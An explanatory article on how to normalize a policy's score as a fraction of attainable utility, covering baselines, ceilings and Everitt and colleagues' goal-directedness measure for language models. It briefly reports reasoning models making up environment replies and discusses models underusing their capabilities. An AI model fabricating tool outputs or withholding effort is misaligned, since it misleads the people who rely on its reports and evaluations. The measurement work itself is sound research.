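# Choosing the zero point when a policy is scored as a fraction of attainable utility

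## What a competence score measures and why it needs a zero point

A competence score states how well a decision-maker performs a task, as a fraction of the best possible performance. Researchers who train software to play video games or control simulated robots routinely report such fractions, usually as percentages, because the raw results of different tasks come in unrelated units. The score needs one performance fixed at 1 and another fixed at 0. Defensible choices for the 0 include acting at random, doing as badly as possible and doing nothing. The same behaviour can get very different scores depending on which one the scorer picks.

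### Environments, policies and utilities

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines the parts of a scored task. An environment consists of a set of states, a starting state, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a rule for how much of the state the agent perceives. A policy, which the paper calls an "agent function", gives an action for every possible sequence of perceptions so far or, more generally, a probability for each action. Running a policy in an environment produces a history of states, and a utility function assigns a number to each possible history, with higher numbers for better ones.

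Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to both the agent and the environment. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. In one of their examples, a mail-sorting machine is judged on whether it sorts accurately, rejects few letters and avoids jams, regardless of how it works inside.

When outcomes depend on chance, the relevant quantity is expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Arbital's *Utility function* gives the example of an agent whose utilities are 0 for no ice cream, 5 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate. This agent prefers a 70% chance of chocolate (expected utility 5.6) to vanilla for sure (5), and vanilla for sure to an even chance of chocolate or nothing (4). The value of a policy π, written V(π), is the expected utility that π obtains in a given environment under a given utility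 function.

Adding 5 to each of the ice-cream utilities, or doubling them all, keeps the three options in the same order, and the same is true of any other set of gambles. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation, and it doesn't change the agent's preferences. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out a theorem that if an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the usual axioms, some utility function represents them and is unique up to positive affine transformation. These transformations don't change the best policies either, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) relies on this in its proofs. So neither the agent's preferences nor its behaviour could settle whether the "real" utilities are 0, 5 and 8 or 5, 10 and 13.

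Other transformations can reverse a preference between gambles, even when they preserve the order of the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares an even chance of utilities 2 and 4 with an even chance of 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble is preferred. Raising the 5 to 10 preserves the order of the outcomes but changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second is now preferred. Expected utility therefore requires a scale with meaningful intervals, although its zero and unit are arbitrary.

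### Why dividing by the maximum fails

If a policy's score is its value divided by V\*, the value of the best attainable policy, the score depends on where the utility scale puts zero. Suppose a policy obtains 6 and the best obtains 10, a ratio of 0.60. Adding 90 to every utility changes the values to 96 and 100 and raises the ratio to 0.96, even though the agent's preferences and behavior are the same.

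Adding a constant to every utility can inflate a policy's score, but it can also make the score negative or push it above 1. If the policy's utility is 6 and the best attainable is 10, subtracting 8 from every utility gives a ratio of −2 divided by 2, or −1. Subtracting 20 gives −14 divided by −10, or 1.4, even though the policy falls short of the best. For such a policy, the right constant can give the ratio any value except 1.

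Temperature has the same structure. Roberts, in a 1985 passage quoted in *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement*, calls it meaningless to say that a room is twice as warm as the air outside, because the claim might be true in Fahrenheit and false in Centigrade. "Twice as heavy", however, is true in every unit of weight or in none. Ratios of differences avoid this problem. Open Measure's *Basic Empirical Operations* explains that no date is twice another date, since the calendar's starting year is a convention, but one period of time can be double another. A period is the difference between two dates, so the starting year cancels out.

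This problem arises in *Co-Design Gym* (Newatia, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026), which tests methods that design a machine and its controller together. In one task, which concerns a small electricity grid, a random policy has a return of −53,173 and the theoretical maximum is 720. One method reached −25,107. Dividing that by the maximum gives about −35, which makes no sense as a fraction. Newatia and colleagues instead measure from the random policy's return, and the method scores 52.1%, the share it covered of the distance from that return to the maximum.

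More than a decade earlier, *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare et al., 2012) described a related weakness in scoring Atari games. It discusses normalizing a game score by dividing it by the absolute value of a random player's average score, with the zero left at 0 points. Bellemare and colleagues object that the result is "generally not translation invariant", meaning that it changes when a constant is added to all of a game's scores. It also becomes very large when the divisor is near 0. In *Freeway*, the random player scores almost nothing, so learning agents that scored 10 to 20 points had normalized scores in the thousands.

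### Measuring from a policy

The repair is to subtract before dividing. Choose a baseline policy b, place its value at 0, and place V\* at 1:

Competence score = (V(π) − V(b)) / (V\* − V(b))

The result is the fraction of the distance from zero point to ceiling that the policy covers. To see that it survives any positive affine transformation, replace U by aU + c, with a greater than 0. The value of every policy then changes from V to aV + c, and the score becomes

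(aV(π) + c − aV(b) − c) / (aV\* + c − aV(b) − c) = a(V(π) − V(b)) / a(V\* − V(b)),

which is the old score once the a's cancel.

The cancellation requires the baseline to be transformed along with the other values. Suppose the scorer had used a fixed number k in place of V(b). After the transformation, the score is (aV(π) + c − k) / (aV\* + c − k), which equals the score on the original scale with the zero at (k − c)/a. In the example above, k was 0, a was 1 and c was 90, so the ratio of 0.96 is the score measured from −90 on the original scale, where the policy's value was 6. Unless the policy is optimal, the score is unchanged only if the transformation maps k to itself.

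*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) imposes the same condition on a different quantity, which is how far a system's behaviour aims at a given utility function. Utility functions are usually defined only up to translation and rescaling, so the measurement must not change under either.

A score between 0 and 1 can also be read as a gamble, because decision theorists construct utilities from preferences between lotteries. *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and who is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is then three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of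 the way up, although the bare ratio of Bangkok to Cardiff has changed from 0.75 to 0.80. Likewise, a policy with a competence score of 0.75 is worth as much as a lottery that hands the task to the best policy with probability 0.75 and to the baseline with probability 0.25, so readers need to know what the baseline is to interpret the score.

### One tower, three scores

A small building task shows how much hangs on the choice. An agent has four blocks, and the height of each is random, uniform between 5 and 10 cm and independent of the others. The agent must stack two of them, and its utility is the height of the tower in centimetres. (The task is adapted from one that Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, gave to language models.)

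Four random points divide the interval from 5 to 10 cm into five pieces that average 1 cm each, so the four blocks, sorted from shortest to tallest, average 6, 7, 8 and 9 cm. An agent that always picks the two tallest averages a combined height of 17 cm, and one that always picks the two shortest averages 13 cm. An agent that picks at random averages 15 cm, twice the mean block height of 7.5 cm. Suppose that an agent with a slightly unreliable ruler averages 16.5 cm and a much clumsier agent averages 14 cm.

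| Zero point | V(b) | Agent averaging 16.5 cm | Agent averaging 14 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building nothing | 0 cm | 16.5 / 17 = 0.97 | 14 / 17 = 0.82 |
| Worst pair | 13 cm | 3.5 / 4 = 0.875 | 1 / 4 = 0.25 |
| Random pair | 15 cm | 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 | −1 / 2 = −0.50 |

The first agent falls half a centimetre short of the best in every row, but the span used to score that shortfall changes from 17 cm to 4 cm to 2 cm. All three scores are correct, and they measure different things. Measuring from an empty table gives credit for height that every agent obeying the rules gets on average, so even an agent that deliberately picks the two shortest blocks every time scores 13/17, or 0.76, and one that picks blindly scores 0.88. With the worst pair at 0, the score covers only the part of the height that the choice of blocks can affect. Setting the random pair at 0 narrows the span further, to the improvement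 over choosing without looking.

The empty table also shows why the zero point should be the value of a policy, even where the number 0 looks natural. If the table is 75 cm high and someone measures the tower from the floor, the first agent averages 91.5 cm against a best of 92 cm, and the bare ratio rises from 0.97 to 0.995. If the zero point is the value of building nothing, it also rises, to 75 cm, and the score is still 16.5/17.

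### Scores below 0, above 1 and undefined

A negative score means that the policy does worse than the baseline. The clumsy agent in the table does worse than a random choice of two blocks but has a positive score in the other two rows, so the sign is meaningful only relative to the baseline. Everitt and colleagues, who place a uniformly random policy at 0, call the negative range "anti-goal-directedness". The lowest possible score depends on how far the worst policy lies below the baseline compared with how far the best lies above it, so it need not be −1. In the tower task, when the random pair is the zero, the two distances are equal and the worst pair scores exactly −1.

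A score above 1 cannot occur if V\* is the value of the best attainable policy and both values are exact. If one does occur, the scorer may have set the top of the scale below that value, for instance at the performance of a human player or an earlier program. The estimate of the best attainable value may also be wrong, which is how Everitt and colleagues would interpret such a score in their setting. Or the average may come from too few trials. For example, an agent that happens to find blocks of 9.8 and 9.5 cm builds a tower of 19.3 cm, and scoring that single tower on the random-pair scale would give 2.15.

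A reference policy that is not the best one creates a worse problem if it scores below the zero point. *Absolute Policy Optimization* (2023) sets 100% at the score of TRPO, an established learning algorithm, and 0 at the score of a random policy. In some cases TRPO did worse than random. If random play gets 0 points, TRPO −20 and the new agent −10, the formula gives 0.5, although the new agent beat the reference. The paper inverts the fraction when both differences are negative, which gives 2 in this example. But an agent that beats random play still gets a negative score if TRPO did worse than random. If 100% is instead set at the score of the best attainable policy, the denominator can never be negative, because the baseline cannot beat that policy.

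The denominator can be zero, though. If the four blocks all have the same height, every pair makes a tower of the same height, so the score is 0 divided by 0 whether the baseline is the worst pair or a random pair. The score should be undefined here, because when every policy has equal value, the outcome can't show whether a policy is competent. Reporting a 0 or a 1 instead would be making up a result. MacDermott and colleagues give a parallel proposition about goal-directedness: a system can never be goal-directed towards a utility function it cannot affect.

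Tasks that come close to this condition cause more trouble in practice, because the formula still returns a number. If the heights vary only between 7.45 and 7.55 cm, the best pair averages 15.04 cm and a random pair 15.00 cm. An error of 0.02 cm in the agent's average then changes its random-pair score by 0.5, compared with 0.01 in the original task.

### The order of decisions

The scorer should first fix the environment and the utility function, because "best", "worst" and "as good as random" are undefined without them. The next step is to set the ceiling by deciding which policies count as attainable. The scorer then specifies the baseline policy in enough detail that someone else could run it (a "random" policy needs a stated distribution over actions), and checks that its value is below the ceiling by a margin much larger than the measurement error. The scorer should compute the score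 of the policy under test only after these steps, because choosing the zero after seeing the results can raise the tower agent's score from 0.75 to 0.97 with no change in its behavior. Comparisons across several tasks come last, since there a change of zero can alter a ranking as well as the scores. Publishing V(π), V(b) and V\* next to the score takes almost no effort, and a reader who prefers another baseline then needs only that baseline's value to recalculate the score.

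## Setting the top of the scale: what counts as attainable

In the tower task, the ceiling V\* was 17 cm, the average tower height for an agent that always stacks the two tallest blocks. An agent with an unreliable ruler can't always identify those blocks. The scorer can keep the ceiling at 17 cm, or lower it to the best that anyone could do with the same ruler, the best result on record, or the best that this agent could do with full use of its abilities.

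### Four ceilings for one tower

The agent below averages 16.5 cm, and the zero point in every row is 15 cm, the value for a random pair. The last two ceilings are assumed.

| Ceiling | Value | Score | What a score below 1 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum | 17 cm | 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 | An agent that knew every height would do better |
| Best given the agent's information | just under 17 cm | about 0.75 | A better use of the ruler was possible |
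| Best known result | 16.6 cm | 1.5 / 1.6 = 0.94 | Somebody has done better |
| Best within the agent's capabilities | 16.8 cm | 1.5 / 1.8 = 0.83 | This agent could have done better |

The true optimum is the same for every agent and easy to calculate in a small task. But there may be no policy that achieves it, because if the agent's perceptions leave the blocks' heights uncertain, no policy based on those perceptions will find the two tallest blocks every time.

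The best value given the agent's information depends on what the agent can find out. The table is for an agent that can measure each block as often as it likes, so the errors average out and the ceiling approaches 17 cm. If the agent has no ruler and the blocks look alike, no policy does better on average than picking a pair at random. The ceiling then drops to 15 cm, the same as the zero point, so the score is undefined.

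When nobody can compute an optimum, scorers use the best known result as the top of the scale. In video games, this is often a skilled human player's score. The top then changes with each new record. If another agent raises the record height from 16.6 to 16.9 cm, the score in the table falls from 0.94 to 0.79, although the first agent's towers are as high as before.

Lowering the ceiling raises every positive score and pushes negative ones further down. The clumsy agent that averages 14 cm goes from −0.50 to −0.56 when the ceiling falls from 17 to 16.8 cm. A capability ceiling also splits the ordinary score into two factors:

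If the zero point is 15, a policy with a utility of 16.5 scores 0.83 when the top of the scale is 16.8 and 0.75 when it is 17. The second score equals the first multiplied by 0.90, which is what a utility of 16.8 scores on the scale that ends at 17: (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = (16.5 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) × (16.8 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75 = 0.83 × 0.90.

The 0.90 measures how much the agent can do, and the 0.83 measures how much of that it did. Comparing agents on the second factor alone can mislead, because each agent is scored against its own maximum. An agent that can build towers of only 16 cm, and does, scores 1 even though its towers are lower than those of the agent with 0.83.

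### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian define "perfect rationality" as maximizing expected utility given the information acquired so far. This does not require omniscience, but they conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist for non-trivial environments, because real machines need time to compute which action to choose.

One way to relax the standard is calculative rationality, which requires only that the agent eventually produce the action that was best when it started deliberating. A chess program can meet this requirement and still take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to move. Another way is metalevel rationality, which requires the best combination of computation and action at each decision. But working out which computation is best also takes time, and is often harder than solving the original problem.

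Their own proposal, bounded optimality, compares programs instead of actions. An architecture M, the machine that runs the agent, can run a certain set of programs, and each program produces one policy when M runs it, delays included. The ceiling is then

V\*<sub>M</sub> = the highest V(π) among the policies π that some program produces on M.

These policies are a subset of all policies, so V\*<sub>M</sub> can't exceed the best value given the agent's information. Some program reaches V\*<sub>M</sub> by construction. A faster machine may raise V\*<sub>M</sub>, in which case the same behaviour scores lower. That seems right if the score is meant to grade the program and not the machine.

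Russell and Subramanian could construct optimal programs only for a simple class of architectures, which they illustrate with the mail-sorting machine. For large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it is also unclear what to count as the fixed architecture. If it is only the computer, the ceiling is set by the best program anyone could write for it, which nobody knows. If it also includes the trained model and its instructions, only one policy is possible, so the model scores 1 whatever it does. A useful capability ceiling has to hold fixed more than the computer but less than the trained model and its instructions.

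### Estimating what a language model could have done

Everitt and colleagues look for that middle ground by testing a model on small subtasks and calculating what it should then achieve on a larger task. They want to know whether language models use the capabilities they have towards a given goal, a property they call goal-directedness. Their Definition 3.1 is

GD(π, c, R) = (E[R<sub>π</sub>] − E[R<sub>π₀</sub>]) / (max E[R<sub>π′</sub>] − E[R<sub>π₀</sub>]), with the maximum over all policies π′ in Π<sub>c</sub>.

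R is the return, or total reward on the task, and E denotes expected value. The baseline policy π₀ acts uniformly at random, c is the agent's level of relevant capability, and Π<sub>c</sub> is the set of all policies with that level. This is the competence score with a ceiling specific to the agent.

Nobody can list the policies in Π<sub>c</sub>, so Everitt and colleagues estimate the maximum with a Monte Carlo simulation, which replays the task many times with random draws. In the Information Gathering task, the original of the tower example, the model can measure blocks as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block that is 0.8 cm, or 0.4 cm for the average of four readings. A separate subtask asks the model only to estimate one block's height, and the experimenters record its errors. Each round of the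 simulation then does the following:

1. It draws the block heights, and the return the model obtained, from a real run of the tower task.
2. It adds to each height an error drawn from the model's results on the estimation subtask.
3. It picks the two blocks with the highest estimates and records their true combined height.
4. It picks two blocks at random and records their combined height for the baseline.

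Suppose the true heights are 9.0, 8.0, 7.5 and 6.0 cm and the drawn errors are −0.2, −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1 cm. The estimates are 8.8, 7.6, 7.8 and 6.1 cm, so the simulation stacks the first and third blocks. It records 16.5 cm, although 17 cm was possible. The average over 10,000 such rounds is the height that a model with these measuring skills should reach if it measures as carefully in the tower task as in the subtask.

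The other three tasks concern two towers, and the model must make the lower one as high as possible.

- In Cognitive Effort, the prompt gives the heights and the model only has to name an arrangement. Three blocks allow 3 arrangements, four allow 7 and five allow 15. Subtasks test how many arrangements the model can think of, how accurately it evaluates them and how well it selects the best. The simulation generates that many arrangements at random, adds evaluation errors, takes the apparent winner and moves as many blocks as the model's selection errors imply.
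- Plan and Execute requires the model to build the towers too. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and there is a 20% chance of a distracting Wikipedia excerpt in the reply. A further subtask tests whether the model can build a specified pair of towers.
- The Combined task withholds the heights, so the model must also measure.

All of these experiments used Blocksworld, a simulated tabletop with blocks. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using 30 random seeds for each task and subtask and 3, 4 and 5 blocks. The oldest was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newest were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They excluded runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's replies,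 which made systematic testing difficult.

### High scores with imperfect towers

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, which is a score of 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest. *GDM paper*, an online discussion of the work (GDM is Google DeepMind), reports scores above 95% for both and above 70% for GPT-4. Even these two appeared to score slightly below 1 on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the gap was so small that Everitt and colleagues do not claim to be certain of it.

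Much of the shortfall came from measuring too little. Models took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro took a single reading of each of five blocks, wrote that it should probably take several, and continued without taking more. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, the maximum block height.

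These scores differ from plain regret, the gap between the best possible return and the one obtained. No model performed perfectly on Plan and Execute, so all had some regret. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness, because they built towers as well within the larger task as they did in the separate subtask. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly in the subtask but did no better than the others on the full task, so their scores were lower. In the tower example, two agents that both average 16.5 cm have the same regret of 0.5 cm, but if one can reach 17 cm and the other only 16.5 cm, their scores are 0.75 and 1.

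The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Results from two other tests were mostly consistent with this. The first measured how many readings a model took when estimating a height, and the second measured whether it tried again when the 15-block tower it was building kept falling down.

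To test whether conversation length caused the shortfall, they also gave the Gemini models the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally performed better than on the composite task, so length alone does not explain the shortfall, although Gemini 1.5 Flash did get worse in long conversations.

### When the ceiling is wrong

A capability ceiling is a prediction. If it is too high, an agent that did its best appears to have slacked, and if it is too low, slacking goes unnoticed. A score above 1 shows that the ceiling is too low, but the score exceeds 1 only when the ceiling is below what the agent actually achieved. For the agent averaging 16.5 cm, a predicted ceiling of 16.4 cm gives a score of 1.07. A predicted ceiling of 16.5 cm gives exactly 1, which looks like full effort even if the agent could have reached 16.8 cm.

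The ceiling will be too high if combining skills is itself a skill that the subtasks do not test. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports an extreme case, with pairs of skills that language models perform well separately. Mean accuracy on digit tasks was between 88.2% and 100% when the two skills were split across two calls to the model, but between 0.9% and 6.4% when one call had to do both. A simulation built from the separate results would put the ceiling near 100%, and the collapse would look like a lack of effort. The digit skills did combine well with operations already familiar from training.

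*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures by language-model agents, finds a similar pattern in longer tasks. Part of the pattern comes from compounding errors. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 independent steps without error only 36% of the time, and a simulation can allow for that. But the review finds that success on long tasks falls faster than a constant error rate would predict, and it suggests that agents rarely notice and undo an early mistake. The score depends on whether failure to recover from mistakes counts as a lack of capability or a lack of persistence, which is debatable.

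Everitt and colleagues reply that the models nearly always understood how to approach the composite tasks. In the two-tower tasks, though, all of them needed a nudge to realize that their first arrangement might not be the best. The models could also work step by step with the blocks, so the one-call failures are a weak analogy. But this reply depends on reading the logs and would have to be made again for every new task.

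The ceiling will be too low if the model tries less hard on the subtasks than on the main task. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks demand less goal-directedness, and cite the observed shortfalls in support. Those shortfalls show that the models did better on the subtasks, but not that they did their best there. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, give a reason to doubt that they did. They asked seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, with and without an exhortation to do well. A panel of language models, blind to the prompt, preferred the exhorted version in 76.8% of decided comparisons, and the effect was statistically clear in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. The exhorted texts were often longer and used rarer words, so some of the gain may reflect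 the judges' bias toward such writing. Even so, performance under an ordinary prompt is a risky estimate of the most a model can do.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested five earlier models, none newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling them that a task was meaningless or futile reliably reduced their effort and performance, while encouragement had mixed effects. When Everitt and colleagues tried both kinds of prompt on Gemini 2.0 Flash in the Information Gathering task, encouragement raised performance and discouragement lowered it, most clearly with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model remained well below its estimated ceiling.

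*GDM paper* raises two further objections. The first is that the method works only for tasks that split cleanly into subtasks from which one can calculate overall performance. Everitt and colleagues answer that if goal-directedness is a stable property, scores on tasks that do split are informative about tasks that don't. The similar ordering across tasks supports this, but all four tasks involve stacking blocks, and they would like hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. The second objection is that with the best models above 95%, the four tasks can't show whether a later model is more goal-directed than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their only real answer is to use harder tasks that a model can solve only by using its full capabilities. A participant in the discussion also asks how Information Gathering can have a score when it has only one subtask. The simulation uses that subtask once for each block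 and assumes that the model then compares its estimates and stacks the chosen blocks without error.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to the idea of an objective measurement. They agree that a capability-based optimum could help with goals beyond an agent's reach. One of their examples is a stone in a maze with cheese. The stone cannot move, so it cannot depart from the best behaviour available to it. But because it has only one policy, its competence score is undefined, as it should be. Their deeper worry is that a goal has no single correct description. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just food, and the measurement depends on which of these the observer writes down. This is less of a problem for the tower task, since the prompt states the goal and the score uses centimetres. It still limits what we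 can infer from a low score, because developers may also have trained a model to be brief, and a model that stops measuring early may be serving that goal well.

### Comparing actions instead of returns

Later work has tested newer models on parts of this problem without calculating the quantity in Definition 3.1. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B moved to a goal square on grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model could see the whole grid, including the walls. The main measure was the fraction of its moves that lay on a shortest route, as found by the standard search algorithm A\*.

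This compares the model with the true optimum but does not normalize returns, and its numbers mean something different from competence scores. Suppose the shortest route takes 10 steps, and the model makes one wrong move and needs 12. Eleven of its 12 moves are optimal, so its accuracy is 0.92. If utility is minus the number of steps, and a random walker nearly always reaches the study's limit of 1.5 times the shortest route (15 steps), the competence score is (15 − 12) / (15 − 10), or 0.60. Accuracy also has no fixed zero. On an open grid with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four directions are optimal, so random moves are right half the time.

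Accuracy also doesn't show how much harm an error does. On grids with two equally short routes, Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key on one of the routes. Accuracy was higher with the key than without it (76.0% against 74.3%), but the model reached the goal less often (71.4% against 75.5%). Both differences are small.

Accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% on the most maze-like. Like regret, these figures can't show whether the model was unable to do better or didn't try. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's internal picture of the grid from its activations, the numbers its network computes while processing the prompt, and then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on that map. The researchers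 attribute a substantial fraction of failures to a faulty picture of the grid.

In effect, the map lowers the ceiling to the best the model could do given its beliefs, but the reconstruction may not capture those beliefs. Some wrong moves will match a wrong map by chance, and at every grid size the model's moves agreed less often with the reconstructed map than with the real grid. Agreement rose when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also gave each move more ways to count as correct. The model's moves also did not change when the researchers altered the activations at a single layer, at the points where the classifier had read them.

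## Using a random policy as the zero

The tower scores in the previous section all used a zero of 15 cm, the average height for an agent that stacks two blocks at random. Scorers often choose a random policy because it ignores everything the agent could learn or work out. Everitt and colleagues describe their random policy as making no use of the agent's capabilities, which suits their question of how fully language models use the capabilities they have. An agent that scores 0.75 on such a scale has achieved three quarters of the possible improvement over the random policy. A score of 0 is harder to interpret, because an agent can try hard and still do no better than chance.

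Random baselines also take little work to produce. Everitt and colleagues simulated theirs without further queries to a language model, whereas a human reference score requires people to do the task.

### Correcting for chance

Subtracting the random policy's value removes the part of a result that luck would have produced anyway. Statisticians make the same correction when they measure how well two people agree. Suppose two doctors read the same 100 scans and give the same verdict on 90 of them. That sounds impressive, but each doctor calls 90 of the 100 scans healthy. If they handed out verdicts at random at those rates, both would say "healthy" on 81% of scans and both would say "ill" on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, places this chance agreement at 0:

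κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

This is a competence score whose maximum is perfect agreement. The correction also works for the grid test of Arghal and colleagues, who measured the share of a model's moves that lay on a shortest route. If random moves are right half the time, 11 right moves out of 12 give a corrected score of (11/12 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2), or 0.83.

An older coefficient, which Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein published in 1954, treats every verdict as equally likely by chance. With two possible verdicts, the doctors would agree half the time by luck, so their score is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80. The doctors and scans are the same as before, so the score changes only because "random" is defined differently.

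### What the baseline draws from

Competence scores can shift just as much. Suppose an agent must walk through a corridor of ten identical-looking squares. At each square it can step forward, or step sideways into a pit, which ends the run. Utility is 1 for reaching the far end and 0 otherwise, so the ceiling is 1. The agent under test steps forward 95% of the time, so it reaches the end in about 60% of its runs (0.95<sup>10</sup>).

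| What the baseline draws at random | Its chance of reaching the end | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| An action at every square | 1/1,024, or 0.001 | 0.60 |
| One of the 11 outcomes (ten pits and the far end) | 1/11, or 0.09 | 0.56 |
| A fixed policy that reacts only to what the agent sees | 1/2 | 0.20 |

The 0.20 arises because the squares look alike, so a fixed policy of this kind must either always step forward or always step sideways. Half of these policies succeed. If a policy may also depend on how many squares the agent has passed, there are 1,024 policies and only one succeeds, which returns the zero to 0.001. So "a policy drawn at random" is ambiguous until the scorer specifies which policies are in the draw.

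Everitt and colleagues define their baseline as a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random, but their simulation samples finished towers rather than actions. This makes no difference in the one-tower task, because an agent issuing random commands would favour no particular block, so its finished towers would also average 15 cm.

The choice of random policy could matter in the tasks with two towers, where utility is the height of the lower one. With three blocks of 5 to 10 cm, the lower tower is a single block whenever both towers are used. The simulation picks one of the three such arrangements at random, averaging 7.5 cm, and the best arrangement averages 8.75 cm. If the baseline instead assigned each block to a tower by coin toss, all three would land in the same tower a quarter of the time, leaving the other with a height of 0, and the average would fall to 5.625 cm. An agent that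 averages 8.125 cm scores 0.50 with the first baseline and 0.80 with the second.

The scorer also has to decide what counts as one action. The language models in these experiments write text, and a command works only if it has the right form. A baseline that typed random characters would almost never issue a valid command, so its average tower would be close to 0 cm. The agent that averages 16.5 cm would then score 0.97 instead of 0.75.

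### Listing an action twice

Even a uniform draw over actions depends on how the task's designer listed them. If there are three actions worth 0, 10 and 20, random choice averages 10, so an agent that averages 15 scores (15 − 10) / (20 − 10), or 0.50. If the designer lists the best action twice, as when two buttons on a game controller have the same effect, random choice averages 12.5. The agent's score then falls to (15 − 12.5) / (20 − 12.5), or 0.33, although its average and the best attainable value are unchanged.

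Listing the worst action twice lowers the zero to 7.5 and raises the score to 0.60. Listing the best action five times instead raises the zero to 15.7 and lowers the score to −0.17, so the duplicates alone make the agent look worse than random.

A designer can remove exact duplicates, but removing near duplicates requires judging how similar two actions must be to count as one. Continuous actions also require a judgement, because the designer must choose which variable to draw uniformly. Two equally valid choices can cover the same range of speeds and give different averages. A driver who picks a speed uniformly between 50 and 100 km/h averages 75 km/h, while one who covers 100 km and picks the travel time uniformly between one and two hours averages 69 km/h.

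### One terrible action

Suppose the original list of 0, 10 and 20 gains a fourth action worth −1000. The random average drops from 10 to −242.5. An agent that always takes the action worth 10 behaves as it did before, but its score rises from 0 to (10 + 242.5) / (20 + 242.5), or about 0.96. A worst-case zero would move even further, from 0 to −1000.

The score of 0.96 is defensible when the disastrous action is tempting or hard to recognize. Random choice picks that action a quarter of the time, so an agent that never picks it has achieved something valuable. But when every agent worth testing avoids the action easily, nearly the whole scale is spent separating random play from everything else, and the agents' scores bunch together at the top.

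The electricity-grid task in *Co-Design Gym* has a scale of this kind, with a return of −53,173 for a random policy and a maximum of 720. A method with a return of −5,000 would score 0.89, and one with a return of 0 would score 0.99. These scores are close even though the returns differ by several times the maximum.

### Long tasks

A random policy usually achieves less on longer tasks. The chance that random steps lead to the end of the corridor is 25% with two squares, 3% with five and about one in a million with twenty. In a long corridor, the zero is therefore almost at the floor, the lowest value any policy can get, and subtracting it changes almost nothing. In the ten-square corridor, the agent's success rate and its competence score are both 0.60. In a two-square corridor, the same agent succeeds 90% of the time, but a quarter of random runs also succeed, so the agent scores 0.87.

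A zero near the floor also gives generous credit for elementary competence. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, notes that someone would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. But a dull, grammatical play is also a vast improvement on shuffled letters. Yudkowsky observes that people instead presume a base level of intelligence and give little credit for what seems obvious to them. He offers this as one reason many people said that AI had made no progress. A scorer who shares that standard needs a baseline policy with some competence.

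Length doesn't have this effect when each step gives a separate reward. In a game where a player picks a number from 1 to 10 each round and gets that many points, random play averages 5.5 points per round. A player who always picks 8 scores (8 − 5.5) / (10 − 5.5), or 0.56, however many rounds there are.

### Counting the choices that would do as well

Instead of comparing an agent with the average random choice, a scorer can ask what share of random choices would do at least as well. Yudkowsky proposed this for outcomes, as a measure of what he calls optimization power. levin (2018), in *A universal score for optimizers*, applies it to actions and calls the result the C-score. With logarithms to base 2, which give an answer in bits, the definition is

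C = −log<sub>2</sub>(number of actions at least as good as the chosen one / number of all actions)

The four blocks in the tower task form six pairs. If the agent stacks the second-best pair, two of the six pairs do at least as well, so C = −log<sub>2</sub>(2/6) = log<sub>2</sub>(3), or about 1.58 bits. The best pair scores 2.58 bits and the worst scores 0. Each additional bit halves the share of random choices that would do at least as well as the agent. An agent that picks a pair at random averages about 1 bit rather than 0, because only the worst pair scores 0.

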